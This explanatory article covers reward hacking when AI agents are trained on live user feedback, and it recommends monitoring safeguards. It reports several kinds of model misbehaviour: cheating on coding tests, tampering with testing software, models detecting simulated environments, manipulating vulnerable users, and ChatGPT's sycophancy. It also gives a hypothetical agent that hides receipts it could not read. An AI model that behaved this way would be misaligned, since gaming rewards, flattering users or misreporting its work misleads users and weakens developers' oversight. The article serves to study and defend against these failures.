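Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, and that works as intended. Developers didn't ask Tab for anything, so they lose little when it suggests nothing. But someone who asks an agent to total the March receipts wants a spreadsheet, and an agent that keeps asking which format they prefer fails them.

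### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects users' reactions and turns them into rewards. But they also argue that live training makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

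Some cheats do work only in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted code for the agent to find. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake, and then try tricks to get a better reward.

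But Composer's two loopholes are poor evidence for the argument. The users who got broken calls and needless questions were probably annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance. Cursor's monitoring caught the fall in editing. Jackson and colleagues say their argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", but such a reward would have no loopholes.

Developers can also use hacks to find bugs in simulations. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team filtered out badly specified coding tasks and monitored what the agent did in the rest. The share of test problems that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

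*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs a simulated task when an agent exploits a flaw in it. The system leaves the agent's reward unchanged so that the agent has no reason to hide the exploit. Across 20 experiments, this method cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%.

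Users may also fail to notice that a model is manipulating them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

### Training for hearts and thumbs

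User feedback can mislead even when users aren't fooled, because they may reward something other than good work. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to attract "Love Reactions", the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so the researchers first trained a reward model to predict which replies would. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction closely tracked the actual rate of hearts (correlation 0.95).

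They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
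| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Of the two versions trained for hearts, the aggressive one sometimes said "bye" in reply after reply. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

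Users did give the aggressive version more hearts, so an A/B test that counted only hearts would have favoured it. The reward model had predicted hearts well for chatbots that weren't trained to earn them, but this didn't make it a safe target for training. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

Detecting changes in rare signals also takes very large samples. With a million prompts per group, the moderate version's 9.7% gain could plausibly be anything from 0.7% to 18.7%. If each reaction is independent, detecting a gain of 2.28%, the size Cursor reported for edits, would take about 15 million prompts per group. If edits normally persist 80% of the time (an invented figure), about 3,600 edits per group would be enough to detect the same relative gain.

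OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment covers several changes made together, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

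Before the launch, automated tests looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users over the testers. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

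Thumbs-up ratings can distort an agent's behaviour in other ways too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on improving a conversational model in live use, reports that people often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Composer's reward, by contrast, encouraged too many questions. *CharacterFlywheel* did not train directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

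An office agent trained on star ratings could learn the same habits. It might send the receipts spreadsheet with a cheerful message that everything is in order, without mentioning the two receipts it couldn't read.

### What to monitor

A developer who trains on live use needs at least four safeguards against this:

- **Signals kept out of the reward:** A hack that raises the reward will also raise any measure that uses the same signal. If an office agent trains on whether people keep its spreadsheets, the developer could separately track corrections at the end of the quarter and messages sent to unexpected recipients.
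- **Rates of ordinary behaviour:** The developer should track how often the agent asks questions, makes edits, makes broken tool calls and ends conversations. A large change in either direction needs an explanation, even if users seem happier.
- **Regular human audits:** People should read a random sample of attempts, including any that the training system discards. Composer's broken calls were among the discarded examples.
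- **A way to roll back:** The developer should keep earlier versions ready to restore, and decide in advance who can order this.

It isn't always obvious which behaviours to count. The Qwen Team examined how suspicious behaviours related to reward. Agents passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts, 72.3% of those in which they had retrieved an existing solution, and 41.5% of those in which they had tampered with the testing software. Training is more likely to spread a behaviour that goes with higher rewards, so retrieving solutions was more urgent to stop, although the association was weak.

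Some models make more mistakes with a given tool than others do, so Heule and Katz set a separate baseline for each tool and each model. Cursor also found that the rate at which developers accept an agent's code rises by about 6% with each standard deviation of experience, so an influx of senior developers could make the agent seem to have improved. Comparing randomly assigned groups over the same period avoids this error.

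Frequent releases can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new version makes 0.5% fewer edits than the last, too small a change to trigger an alarm. With a release every five hours, the editing rate would fall by about 15% in a week. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed one from several weeks earlier, ideally by leaving a small random group of users on the old version.

Audits have to be large enough to find problems that affect few people. If a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing them all, while a sample of 200 has a 2% chance. Auditors also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI's testers had doubts but couldn't block the launch, and the company has since committed to blocking launches over concerns like theirs, even when A/B tests look good.

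Restoring an old version doesn't repair the reward. If the developer resumes training with the same formula, the model will probably find the same loophole again. The developer should also set aside the reactions collected while the faulty version was live.

### When agents work for hours

Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Feedback will be rarer but "crisper", because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

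Rarer feedback makes it harder to keep the data fresh. If users judge a tenth as many results per hour, a batch that took five hours to collect will take 50. A developer who doesn't want to wait can use batches a tenth of the size, but the noise will be about three times as great. More reliable verdicts would make up for some of this.

Each verdict also covers many more actions. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the one mistake barely affects the final reward. Like *ComputerSD*, Cursor trains the model on written advice, but only at the step with the mistake. In this example, the advice would be a list of the available tools.

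Developers will also need signals that describe a complete result. For agents that run on their own computers in the cloud, Cursor tracks how many conversations lead to a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and how many of those requests the users' teams merge. In its figures for June 2026, the merge rate ranged from 59% to 67%. If the merge rate were the only reward, an agent could raise it by proposing only small, safe changes, which is the same weakness that Composer's reward for edits had. Also counting the conversations that produce no pull request would make this harder.

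Delayed feedback also makes a bad version more dangerous. If users take a day to react and the developer still releases every five hours, four or five newer versions may have the same fault before the first complaint arrives. Releasing less often or giving each version to a small group first would help.

Even a quick rollback can't undo what an unsupervised agent has already done. If an agent spends six hours on the quarterly accounts and posts the receipts to the whole staff in the first ten minutes, the user may not find out until the afternoon. A check on recipients has to run before the agent posts anything, because the user's reaction will come too late to prevent the harm.
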